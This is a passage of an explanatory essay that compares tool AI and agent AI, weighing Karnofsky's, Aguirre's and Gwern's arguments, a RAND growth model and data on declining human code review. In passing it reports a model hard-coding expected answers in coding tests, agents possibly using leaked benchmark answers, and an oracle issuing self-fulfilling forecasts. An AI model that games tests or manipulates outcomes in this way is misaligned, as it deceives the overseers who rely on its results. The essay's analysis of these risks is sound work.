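# Agentic AI versus tool AI: economic incentives and whether a coordinated ban could hold

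## What separates a tool AI from an agent AI?

A tool AI supplies information or proposals and leaves the action to someone else. A program that marks a suspected tumour on a scan is a tool because a doctor decides what to do next. An agent AI pursues a goal over many steps and acts without a person approving each one. For example, a traveller might leave an agent to compare flights, pay for a ticket and rebook if the airline cancels.

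Some researchers think nobody should build the most capable agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object to systems that write and run their own code beyond the limits people have set. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to halt work on AI that is at once autonomous, general and more capable than people, and to favour powerful tools instead.

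A common reply to such proposals combines three claims: agents are worth so much more than tools that somebody will build them whatever the danger, the expected gains justify the risk, and no international ban would hold. The first claim already assumes that governments will fail to stop anyone. Economics can establish only that agents earn more than tools and that companies will therefore want to build them. Gwern defends this narrower claim in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents are better at both acting and learning. Even if he is right, that doesn't show the risk is worth taking. A company collects the revenue from its agent, while a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product, so an agent can be very profitable even if its risks to the world outweigh its benefits.

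Whether the gains justify the risk depends on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50 has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4, so by that measure it is worth taking. For advanced AI, the loss side includes existential risk, the probability of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The gains are largely economic, and extra consumption is worth less to people the richer they already are. Economists measure how quickly its value falls with a risk aversion parameter, γ (gamma). In the usual formula, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to consumption raised to the power γ, so doubling a person's consumption halves the value of the next dollar if γ is 1 and cuts it to an eighth if γ is 3.

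Even if a ban were desirable by this reckoning, it could still fail. It would have to bind the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. It would need verification, a way for parties to an agreement to check that the others comply. It would also have to survive defection, which is breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. More valuable agents would make defection more tempting, but the chance of being caught may also be high. Aguirre would enforce limits through compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers often count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and he estimates that training models such as the GPT series takes about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ of them.

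### Display or execute

The distinction between tools and agents became prominent through a dispute about charitable donations. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donations to the institute, a small organization concerned with superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The institute hoped to give such a system goals that were safe for humanity. Researchers now discuss this problem as alignment, which means the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Karnofsky thought the plan was reckless. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, though he admitted he had no tight argument for the figure.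 He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way, and this one allowed for no trial run.

Karnofsky's example of a tool AI was Google Maps. When a driver wants the quickest way to an airport, the software calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. In this case, it scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic. Up to this point, a tool and an agent can be identical. The tool then displays the best route, ideally with its likely consequences and the runners-up, and the driver may follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent executes A, as a self-driving car would. If programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can choose whether the software displays the result or acts on it. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this choice. IBM's Watson, which answered questions aloud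 on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead have listed its top candidate answers with a score for each.

The safety argument depends on that second instruction. A program does not maximise anything by summarising a calculation, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception in the summary. The program might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but people could inspect its reasoning and test its proposals before acting on them.

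Some people had told Karnofsky that teams racing for power would build agents instead of tools. He answered that this called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts his answer in full. One reader of the repost objected that humanity builds whatever it learns how to build, and gave the atomic bomb as proof. Another replied that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a cobalt bomb.

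Karnofsky also distinguished his tool from the oracle, an older idea. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and they find even this hard to control. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* contrasts the oracle with the "genie", which tries to fulfil its owner's wishes, and the "sovereign", which acts on its own goals. An oracle and a tool look the same from outside, since both only produce answers. Karnofsky's distinction was that the oracles in this literature were agents with goals, confined to a box or designed to want to be helpful, whereas his tool had no goal.

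A system's goals matter even if its output is only words. As a commenter under Karnofsky's essay pointed out, a sufficiently powerful oracle whose goal is to make correct predictions could model the effects of its own forecasts and issue self-fulfilling ones. A forecast of a bank run, for instance, can start one. Leaving any such goal out of the system's calculation rules this out, whereas restricting the system to answers does not.

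That condition was easier to check in 2012, when programmers wrote the steps of a route planner and could read them. Today's AI models are produced by training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and Aguirre describes those numbers as largely inscrutable. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of advanced AI, goes further and argues that training for effectiveness makes models more agent-like whether or not their engineers want this. One of its examples is Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in some coding tests returned the expected answers directly instead of a general solution. This is good evidence that training can reward behaviour nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence of lasting goals. Even so, it weakens Karnofsky's distinction, which still reliably describes what happens to a model's output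 but explains less than he hoped about how that output arose.

### Degrees of autonomy

The line between displaying and executing is also less sharp than two instruction sets suggest. Karnofsky allowed that a tool might come to collect its own data, and that people might drop particular review steps once those steps had proved to work. A systems administrator who commented on his essay said that in his daily work he would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, give it the power to act with as little human input as possible.

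Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face treat agency as a spectrum with five levels. A program's level depends on how much an AI model's output, rather than people, determines what the program does.

| Level | What the model's output determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | The whole course of the program |
| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | How each path works |
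| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Which functions the program offers |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | Nothing, once the system is running |

(A "tool call" in this scheme is a model's use of some other program, such as a search engine or a calculator, and has no connection with tool AI.)

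Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the more control people give up, the more risk they face, partly because errors compound. A mistaken answer from a simple processor misleads one reader, who may notice, while the same mistake inside a multi-step agent becomes the starting point for the next step. Aguirre calculates that a 20-step task succeeds only about half the time if each step succeeds 97% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is conceptual, drawn from product descriptions, surveys and earlier literature, and they don't measure harm at each level of autonomy. They also grant that usefulness rises with autonomy, and they favour semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, over a return to the least autonomous ones.

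The same coding task can be done at most points in this range. Suppose an online shop charges some customers the wrong tax. In the simplest arrangement, a chatbot serves as a tool in Karnofsky's sense. A programmer pastes the faulty code into it, reads the suggested correction, and copies it into the shop's software if it looks right.

The programmer might next connect the same model to the shop's files. The system finds the relevant passage, drafts a change and waits for the programmer to approve or reject each edit before it takes effect. The software now carries out the edits, but it is still a tool because a person authorises every action. It becomes an agent when the programmer approves whole classes of action in advance and asks to see only the risky ones, such as a change to the live shop. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call the person in this position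 an "approver". Their five levels follow the user's role, from "operator" through "collaborator", "consultant" and "approver" to "observer". They place Devin and SWE Agent, two coding systems, at the approver level.

At the agent end of the spectrum, the programmer types one sentence about the tax error and goes home. The system reproduces the fault, edits the code, runs tests, tries again when they fail, and installs the result. The programmer is now an observer, with an activity log and an emergency off switch. The underlying model may be the same throughout, but the surrounding software and the permissions have changed.

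The middle of the scale is probably the hardest place to draw a legal line. Feng and colleagues list an open problem for the approver level: how to keep users from losing attention and giving meaningless approvals. A programmer who clicks "yes" two hundred times a day without reading has an agent, even if the settings require approval. Sources also disagree somewhat about the top of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, repeats a judgement from 2025 that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Feng and colleagues had by then placed two research systems at their observer level: Voyager, which plays the video game *Minecraft*, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. A boundary is still possible despite these problems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) points out that regulation and industry practice for cars are already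 based on graded levels of driving automation.

As of late 2026, the best-known measure of what agents can do has reached its upper limit. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, and an agent that succeeds half the time is still far from reliable enough to work unchecked.

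### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre objects to AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at levels matching or exceeding those of the most capable people. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, and intelligence is its competence at cognitive work. He includes these two because autonomy alone does not make a system dangerous. A thermostat, for example, acts all day without approval.

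In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre gives examples of systems that have only one of three properties (autonomy, generality and capability). A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it is neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general, but it doesn't act on its own or perform very well. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is highly capable, but only at that game. Systems with two of the properties are more widely useful and carry more risk, but Aguirre thinks people could manage them with considerable effort. For example, a brilliant general adviser that only answers questions would be permissible.

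People keep some control over a system that lacks any one of autonomy, generality or superior intelligence. Without autonomy, someone has to act on the system's advice and can decline. A system without generality cannot carry its plans far beyond its own field, and if it lacks superior intelligence, people can understand and outmanoeuvre it. People lose all of these checks when a system has all three properties. Aguirre observes that only humans currently have the full combination, and that it would allow AI to replace people wholesale instead of assisting them. He adds that general systems are unpredictable in both what they do and how well they do it, which matters far more once they act for themselves. He contrasts a pet tiger with a chainsaw, which can maim its user but has no inclinations of its own.

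The argument is persuasive about where the greatest danger lies, but less so about the safety of systems with only two of the three properties. As the coding example suggests, such a system can easily gain the third if adding autonomy to a capable general model takes only new permissions and some surrounding software. Aguirre also asks for a guarantee that limits the scope of action of any system with some autonomy, by which he means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers supply such figures in other safety-critical fields, but he concedes that the mathematical proofs he hopes will provide them for general AI models are a very ambitious programme.

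Aguirre also uses the word "tool" more broadly than Karnofsky did. His tool AI includes "competent but narrow and controllable agents", so a system that repairs tax errors overnight and can do nothing else might qualify. This matters to the economic dispute because a ban on the full combination would forgo fairly little income if narrow agents count as tools, but much more if a person must approve every action a tool takes.

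## Why would agents outcompete tools?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they have an economic advantage and are more intelligent. Tools are at an economic disadvantage because a person who must approve every step slows the system down and may eventually make its results worse. Agents can choose what to compute, look up and learn from, so they should give better answers than systems that can't, even if people only ever ask them questions.

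### The human bottleneck

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the most that a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction p of the work goes N times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N) times as fast. As N grows, this speedup approaches 1 / (1 − p). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the formula to people working with AI, where 1 − p is the share of the work that still needs human judgement. If human review takes half the original time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double output. If review takes a tenth of the original time, the limit is tenfold.

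The faster the rest of a job becomes, the more a company gains by removing the reviewer. If a job takes nine hours of work and one hour of review, dropping the review cuts the total from ten hours to nine, which raises output by about 11%. If an AI later does the work in six minutes, the job takes 66 minutes with review and six without, so dropping the review makes it eleven times as fast. At that point, Gwern argues, a company may prefer an AI that is worse in many respects as long as it is cheap or fast enough to run alone.

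Gwern's clearest example is high-frequency trading, where software trades within tiny fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, faster software can at most double the firm's trading speed, and its rivals will take the profits. Gwern thinks no profitable firm can keep many people in this loop. He adds that the same speed makes failures expensive, because losses can mount before anyone understands the fault, and gives the trading firm Knight Capital as an example.

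Human-assisted chess shows how review can also stop improving quality. Grandmasters who partnered with a chess program at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, they left most of the play to the software but still helped a great deal by choosing among moves suggested by several programs. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including slips of the mouse. People now mostly prepare openings for the program to use. This change is easy to see in chess because every game has a winner. Most companies have no comparable way to score their reviewers, so they could keep useless ones for years or dismiss people who were preventing disasters.

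*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 software developers at a company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review, grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company kept pace mainly by relying less on human review. The share of changes that human reviewers looked at fell from 89% before the surge to 68% by the end, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on also fell, from 39% to 21%.

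This is roughly what Gwern's argument predicts, and it did no visible harm to the company, where the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. He et al. warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and where they expected unusually large gains. But people seem to be paying less attention elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

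The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) does not support the idea that a company can remove the difficulty of handling more code by keeping its reviewers and giving them AI assistance. The evidence is only correlational, though, and interviews suggest that overloaded teams may be the ones that turn to AI review.

Amdahl's law also limits what agents can gain. In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), an AI speeds up a step twentyfold, but that step takes a fifth of the total time, so the whole job becomes only 1.235 times as fast. The paper also notes that real work is rarely a single queue. A reviewer can check one piece while the AI prepares the next, so review causes less delay than the formula implies. Removing people also leaves other bottlenecks. In the experiments of *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026),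 adding more AI agents to a team barely helped when each step depended on the one before.

### Better answers through action

Gwern defines action very broadly in his argument about intelligence. In his sense, a neural network acts when it chooses which parts of a text to focus on, how long to compute before answering, or what to fetch from an external memory. It can also act during training by choosing which examples to learn from. He argues that such choices help because most data is redundant. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat needs more cats, and a system that can request them will learn faster than one that receives another random batch.

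Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a compound breaks down. If she tests temperatures at random, she needs about a thousand tests to locate it within about a degree. If she always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, she needs only ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. For a tolerated error of ε, the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε when she tests at random, but only to log(1/ε) when she uses each result to choose the next test. Gwern cites this result for a toy problem, and says gains of 50% or more are possible in more realistic statistical experiments.

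Action can also produce data that nobody has collected. AlphaGo first learned Go by predicting the moves in a collection of human games, which brought it to a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that never appeared in those games. Expert games also leave out terrible moves, so a program trained only on expert games may respond badly when an opponent makes one.

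AlphaGo's self-play is an example of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards they bring. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have used this method to train leading language models to reason at length before they answer. Many of these models can also search the web and run code, so researchers can test fairly directly whether acting improves their answers.

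In Anthropic's tests on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge, Claude Mythos Preview answered 56.8% correctly by reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could search, open web pages and run code. These abilities reduced its errors by about 18%. According to *HLE With Tools*, from the benchmark index LLM Reference, DeepSeek reported a larger improvement for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, from 42.7% to 60.0%.

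Some of the gain might come from the model finding leaked answers. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam and had another model read the transcripts for cheating, although such checks can miss cases. In its system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector flagged three more instances. Such a small correction suggests cheating explains little of the improvement. In the run with search, Mythos could also use up to three million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so longer work may have contributed as well as search.

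Longer reasoning does help on this exam. All Things How, a technology site, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% at its lowest effort setting and 55.4% at its second highest. Memory can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, the model scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between requests. The model acted as an agent in both tests, so the results support Gwern's point about memory but don't show how a tool would compare.

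The results support his claim that acting improves answers, but mostly for actions that a tool could also take. A model that searches the web and then gives its answer to a person leaves the important decision to that person, so it is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Banning all internal choices and lookups would make AI much less capable, but requiring a person to approve payments or changes to live software would preserve nearly all of these gains.

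A better reason to let a system act without approval is that it can learn from real consequences. YouTube used to recommend videos with software that predicted what a person would watch next. Gwern describes how YouTube replaced it with a system trained by reinforcement learning, which accounted for how each recommendation affected later viewing. The system's lead author called the change YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years. The system had to try recommendations on real people to learn their effects, and no one could have approved each one by hand.

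### An agent can always decline to act

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can match or beat tools at everything. An agent can act exactly like a tool by only answering questions. Since every strategy open to the tool is also open to the agent, the agent's best strategy can't score lower than the tool's, and it scores higher on any problem where taking action helps.

The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. It also assumes a horizon long enough for the agent to benefit from exploration, by which Gwern means trying unfamiliar actions and accepting some early mistakes. These conditions are easy to meet in Go, where a program can lose a million practice games with little harm, but much harder to meet in surgery.

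A deeper difficulty is that the proof compares the best possible strategies, whereas customers buy whatever strategy training happened to find. Two minor faults in current models show that a system can have the option to stop without using it well. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 checks its work too much when developers give it verification instructions they wrote for earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly lower on *Humanity's Last Exam* at its highest effort setting than at the one below, 54.7% against 55.4%, although a difference that small could be chance.

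The proof also depends on what the score measures. If the score is the company's profit, it leaves out harm to everyone else. Even the owner may have reason to prefer the smaller set of strategies, because it can offer a certainty that has no value in the proof. A bank knows that software with no access to its accounts cannot move money, but with an agent that has learned not to move money, it has to trust the training.

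### Prediction on static data

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disputes how much intelligence comes from acting. He accepts that agents are useful and doesn't claim that tools could bring the same economic benefits, but he argues that the two have different, specialised roles. In models such as GPT-3.5, he wrote, 99.9% of the computing went into training a system to predict the next piece of text in a fixed body of data, and a light layer on top turned this predictor into a useful chatbot. He calls the predictor an "intelligence forklift" because it supplies most of the capability for whatever product developers build around it. He expects this division to last because training on that scale involves trillions of small adjustments, and no system could make them all by acting and waiting for a reward each time.

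Gwern answers that text prediction already involves a good deal of agency. People wrote the text while pursuing goals, so a model that learns to continue it also learns to imitate agents, and he counts imitation as a form of reinforcement learning. He stretches the term so far that it is hard to imagine a capable model that would count as evidence against him. A more convincing reply is that the share of computing used for one type of training is a poor measure of how much ability comes from it. A small amount of well-chosen practice can greatly improve a model that already knows a lot, just as a year on the wards teaches a medical student things that a decade of textbooks would not.

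Barak's figure also describes an earlier generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the company's newest model to work on both pre-training (the prediction stage) and reinforcement learning. Prediction probably still supplies most of what such models know. If so, Barak has weakened the claim that a tool must be much less intelligent than an agent, but not the argument about bottlenecks, because even a very intelligent tool has to wait for someone to act on its advice. His predictor is also easy to turn into an agent.

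### Passive software and the cost of mistakes

Many successful programs have never become agents. Spreadsheets and word processors do nothing until somebody uses them, and no program that acts on its own has driven them out of the market. Critics of Gwern add that customers who want software to act still want it to act on their behalf and within limits. Someone who owns a trading program wants it to make them money, and has no use for one with its own goals that might break the law or enrich someone else. Demand for delegation is therefore much narrower than demand for ever more agency.

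Gwern replies that people usually want results. A driver, for example, wants directions only in order to arrive. If Anyone Builds It likewise attributes the companies' push towards agents to what their users want. The survival of spreadsheets is weak evidence against this, since agents can fill them in too, and the program would survive even if no human accountant used it. But it does show that people keep passive software for work they want to think through themselves. The bottleneck argument implies only that this demand may cover a shrinking share of paid work, not that it will disappear.

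Mistakes give companies a stronger reason to keep people involved. Errors compound over a long task, so an unreliable agent needs regular checks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, Liang's formula implies that it must be checked every 22 steps for each stretch of work to have at least an 80% chance of success. At 99.9% reliability per step, a check every 223 steps is enough. Reviewers are therefore valuable while agents are unreliable, but each tenfold cut in the error rate removes about nine-tenths of the checks. Automated tests can remove more of them, which helps explain why agents have advanced so quickly in programming.

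Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect human verification to become the scarce and valuable part of production, because computing keeps making tasks cheaper to carry out while checking the results still takes an expert's time. Their model implies that companies able to certify results and insure customers against failures will earn high returns. They are also sceptical of using one AI to check another, since both may share the same blind spots. On this view, a tool with a good reviewer could outcompete a faster agent wherever customers need someone to take responsibility for the outcome.

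Whether a company pays for that review depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a review costs $50 and catches 90% of errors, and the AI makes a serious error in 1% of cases. The review prevents an average loss of 0.009 times the cost of an error, so it pays for itself if an error costs the company more than about $5,600. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the threshold rises to about $56,000. If the company also bears only a tenth of the harm, an error must cause about $560,000 in total damage before the review is worth buying.

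Catalini and colleagues also conclude, in general terms, that deploying unverified agents becomes rational for a company that keeps the gains while others carry much of the risk. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to remain. In the example above, a law that made the company pay for all the harm it caused would bring the threshold back down to $56,000.

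## How much more are agents worth than tools?

The bottleneck argument implies that agents will earn more than tools, but not how much more. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates the difference by comparing two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI systems do every kind of work at least as well as people, need no supervision and can multiply. Sytsma presents these as extremes and expects reality to fall between them. In his model, agents are worth far more than tools by 2045, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 show a much smaller advantage.

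### Two imaginary economies

Both economies start with the same workers, machines and technology. In Tool World, yearly output Y is:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

K is physical capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the number of human workers. A is the level of technology, which makes each worker more productive. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and Sytsma sets it at the standard value of 0.35. Agent World has an extra term:

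Y = K^α × (A × (L + ω × N))^(1 − α)

N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers each agent can replace. Sytsma varies ω between 1 and 10. Suppose an economy has 100 million workers and adds 20 million agents that each do the work of five workers. Its effective workforce doubles, and output rises by about 57% before anyone builds new machines.

Tool World can grow only through more capital, more workers or better technology. Extra machines help less and less if there are few extra people to use them. Better technology comes from research, and Sytsma assumes that tools raise each researcher's output by between 10% and 90%. That increase happens only once. If a tool makes every researcher 50% more productive, research effort rises by half, then grows only as fast as the number of researchers. New ideas also become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Long-run growth therefore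 depends on population growth, which in Sytsma's model slows from 0.7% a year in 2025 to 0.5% in 2045.

Agent World escapes this limit because companies can buy workers. The number of agents depends on the stock of computers. Agents raise output, and part of that output pays for more computers, which run more agents. Agents also do research, each producing as many ideas as 1 to 20 human researchers. At some point between 2026 and 2030 they become able to replicate themselves, after which their numbers can grow even faster as computing gets cheaper.

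Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from set ranges. He measured the results in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

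On average, the 2045 economy is about 3.6 times as large with agents as with tools. A few extreme runs raise this average a lot, because in some of them Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger. After twenty years at the median growth rates, the economy with agents would be only about 1.65 times as large as the one with tools. In about 2% of runs, the economy grows slightly more slowly with agents than with tools, because agents are inefficient and there is too little computing power to run many of them.

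Growth hardly improves in runs where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers. Where they make up at least 90%, growth becomes extremely fast by 2045. Sytsma puts the advantage over Tool World at more than 15 percentage points a year in one passage and more than 30 in another. He suggests that an economy that only partly adopts agents may get just a fraction of the benefit. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because nobody in the model chooses how many researchers will be agents. Agents dominate research in runs where computing is plentiful and each agent needs little of it, and those conditions also produce fast growth in the rest of the economy.

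### The gap in today's money

A much richer economy in 2045 is worth less today than the ratio of 3.6 suggests. Sytsma discounts future output by 8% a year, so $100 of output in 2045 counts for about $21 in 2025. The two economies also look much alike at first, and in most runs Agent World takes up to 10 or 15 years to pull ahead. The largest gains from agents therefore come in the later years, which are discounted most heavily.

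Sytsma then works out how much larger Tool World's output would have to be for a planner to like both worlds equally. Agent World's output varies widely between runs, so he converts each world's range of outcomes into a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the planner would value as highly as the uncertain range. The necessary boost, b, is given by:

1 + b = certainty equivalent with agents / certainty equivalent with tools

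(The RAND report prints this ratio upside down, but its results match the version above.)

The boost is 23% for a planner with little risk aversion (γ = 0.5), 18% for γ = 2, and 10% for a very cautious planner (γ = 10). It shrinks as risk aversion rises because a cautious planner gives little weight to the runs with exceptionally good outcomes. Tool World's discounted output over the whole period is about 12 times the GDP of 2025, so boosts of 10% to 23% are worth about 1.2 to 2.8 times that year's GDP.

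Tool World would have to offer safety or other benefits worth this much to make up for the lost output. Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest. If a society valued avoiding a catastrophe at 100 times its annual GDP, cutting the probability of one by three percentage points would be enough. He notes that his result resembles that of the economist Charles Jones, who weighs growth against extinction directly. However, the threshold rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times annual GDP when Sytsma lets the difference in growth continue after 2045.

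He also estimates the value of letting agents start to replicate one year earlier. At the same discount rate, the median is about 60% of 2025 GDP, and the middle 90% of runs range from 20% to 380%. The median works out to roughly 5% of GDP per month, or $1.4 trillion in the United States, which would make any delay for safety testing look very expensive.

This figure is probably too high even if the rest of the model is right. The calculation moves the economy's whole growth path forward by a year, including growth that has nothing to do with agents. By the same method, an economy that grew at 2% without agents would seem to gain about 20% of GDP. Sytsma also estimates that a two-year delay would cost about 1.2 times GDP, which is what his most cautious planner would lose by giving up agents until 2045. A short delay can't be as costly as giving up agents altogether. The two figures match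 only because the cost of delay is a median across all runs, whereas the cautious planner gives most weight to the poorest ones.

### Assumptions about agents and tools

Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment, so his agents never pursue harmful goals or cause a catastrophe. He therefore estimates what success would be worth, but not how likely it is. He acknowledges this and describes the result as the benefits side of a larger calculation.

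Sytsma also assumes that agents can fully replace workers, so a company with no human staff could keep growing by adding agents alone. If agents still need people for some steps, the size of the human workforce limits growth in Agent World too. He acknowledges that studies of current AI suggest it complements human labour, which fits Tool World better. He also leaves out agents less productive than the average worker, though he accepts that existing systems may be among them.

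Much of the variation between runs comes from guesses. The most influential is the number of agents a given amount of computing can support. Its range spans a factor of 1,000, and Sytsma calls it highly speculative, with no direct evidence behind it. Another guess is whether agents will make new ideas harder or easier to find than human researchers do. He varies this parameter only between −0.03 and 0.03, but a change of 0.01 can shift the growth gap by one to three percentage points a year.

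The model contains a single advanced economy, with no trade, wars or rival countries. In practice, a country that kept to tools might import goods and ideas from one that used agents, which would reduce its loss. It might also fall behind a rival, and the harm would then be more than economic. Sytsma also assumes a smooth transition, in which displaced workers find something else to do and anger over lost jobs doesn't slow the change. He doesn't model electricity supply directly, although he cites a forecast that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times their 2022 level.

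Sytsma's assumptions about tools are much less favorable. In his model, tools help only researchers and don't directly change how much a nurse, an accountant or a builder can produce. That help stays constant for twenty years, even though the price of computing falls by 15% a year. These assumptions largely explain why he finds that tools add just 0.2 percentage points to growth. His Tool World also excludes narrow autonomous agents, which Aguirre would permit, so a ban of the kind Aguirre proposes would probably cost less than the model implies.

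Other simplifications lower the estimate of agents' value. Sytsma's ranges don't allow for the possibility that agents might transform how research works, or become thousands of times more efficient than people at certain tasks. These possibilities are even harder to estimate than the ones he includes. The model gives good reason to think that agents able to replace workers entirely would be worth much more than tools, but its figure of 3.6 deserves little confidence.

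### What companies have gained so far

Buyers' spending on agents is some evidence of what agents are worth to them. An AI company's total revenue is a poor measure of this spending, because one subscription can pay for both a chatbot and an agent. A clearer figure comes from the software company that He and colleagues studied, where monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Some of the increase came from developers who had previously used another product, Cursor. Developers also had unlimited AI budgets, so they had little reason to ask whether each extra dollar was worth spending.

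Over the same months, the number of pull requests per developer grew only about 1.7-fold. The company's Claude Code spending per pull request therefore grew more than tenfold, to roughly $19. That is still less than a typical developer earns in an hour, so it could easily be a bargain if the extra pull requests are useful.

He and colleagues found that the average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, but they attribute only part of this to AI. After removing changes that affected everyone at the company in the same month, they estimate that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Other statistical methods give smaller effects, some of which could be due to chance. The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so the company wasn't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Developers also produced more new features and bug fixes.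 These figures don't measure whether customers wanted the features, or whether AI-written code had caused some of the bugs.

Even where output rises, companies have trouble finding the benefit in their accounts. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Using agents widely in one department is enough to count as scaling, and no more than about 12% of all respondents reported scaling in any single business function.

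Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. The year before, 39% had reported some effect, according to IT Brief Australia. This is limited evidence against agents, because the question was about AI in general and a company whose gains from AI had grown tenfold would still count only once. However, the share reporting large gains (at least 5% of profit) also stayed at about 6%. Meanwhile, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. People may overestimate their own improvement, or spend the time they save on work that earns their employer nothing.

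### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced where these gains disappear. They combined public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI product. Their sample covers more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted a product with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when far fewer people were using AI privately.

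The study compares three generations of products. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. "Sync" agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches and approves the changes. "Async" agents take a whole task, work on it alone and return a finished pull request. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three, at each stage from writing code to releasing a program. (A commit is a saved bundle of related changes.)

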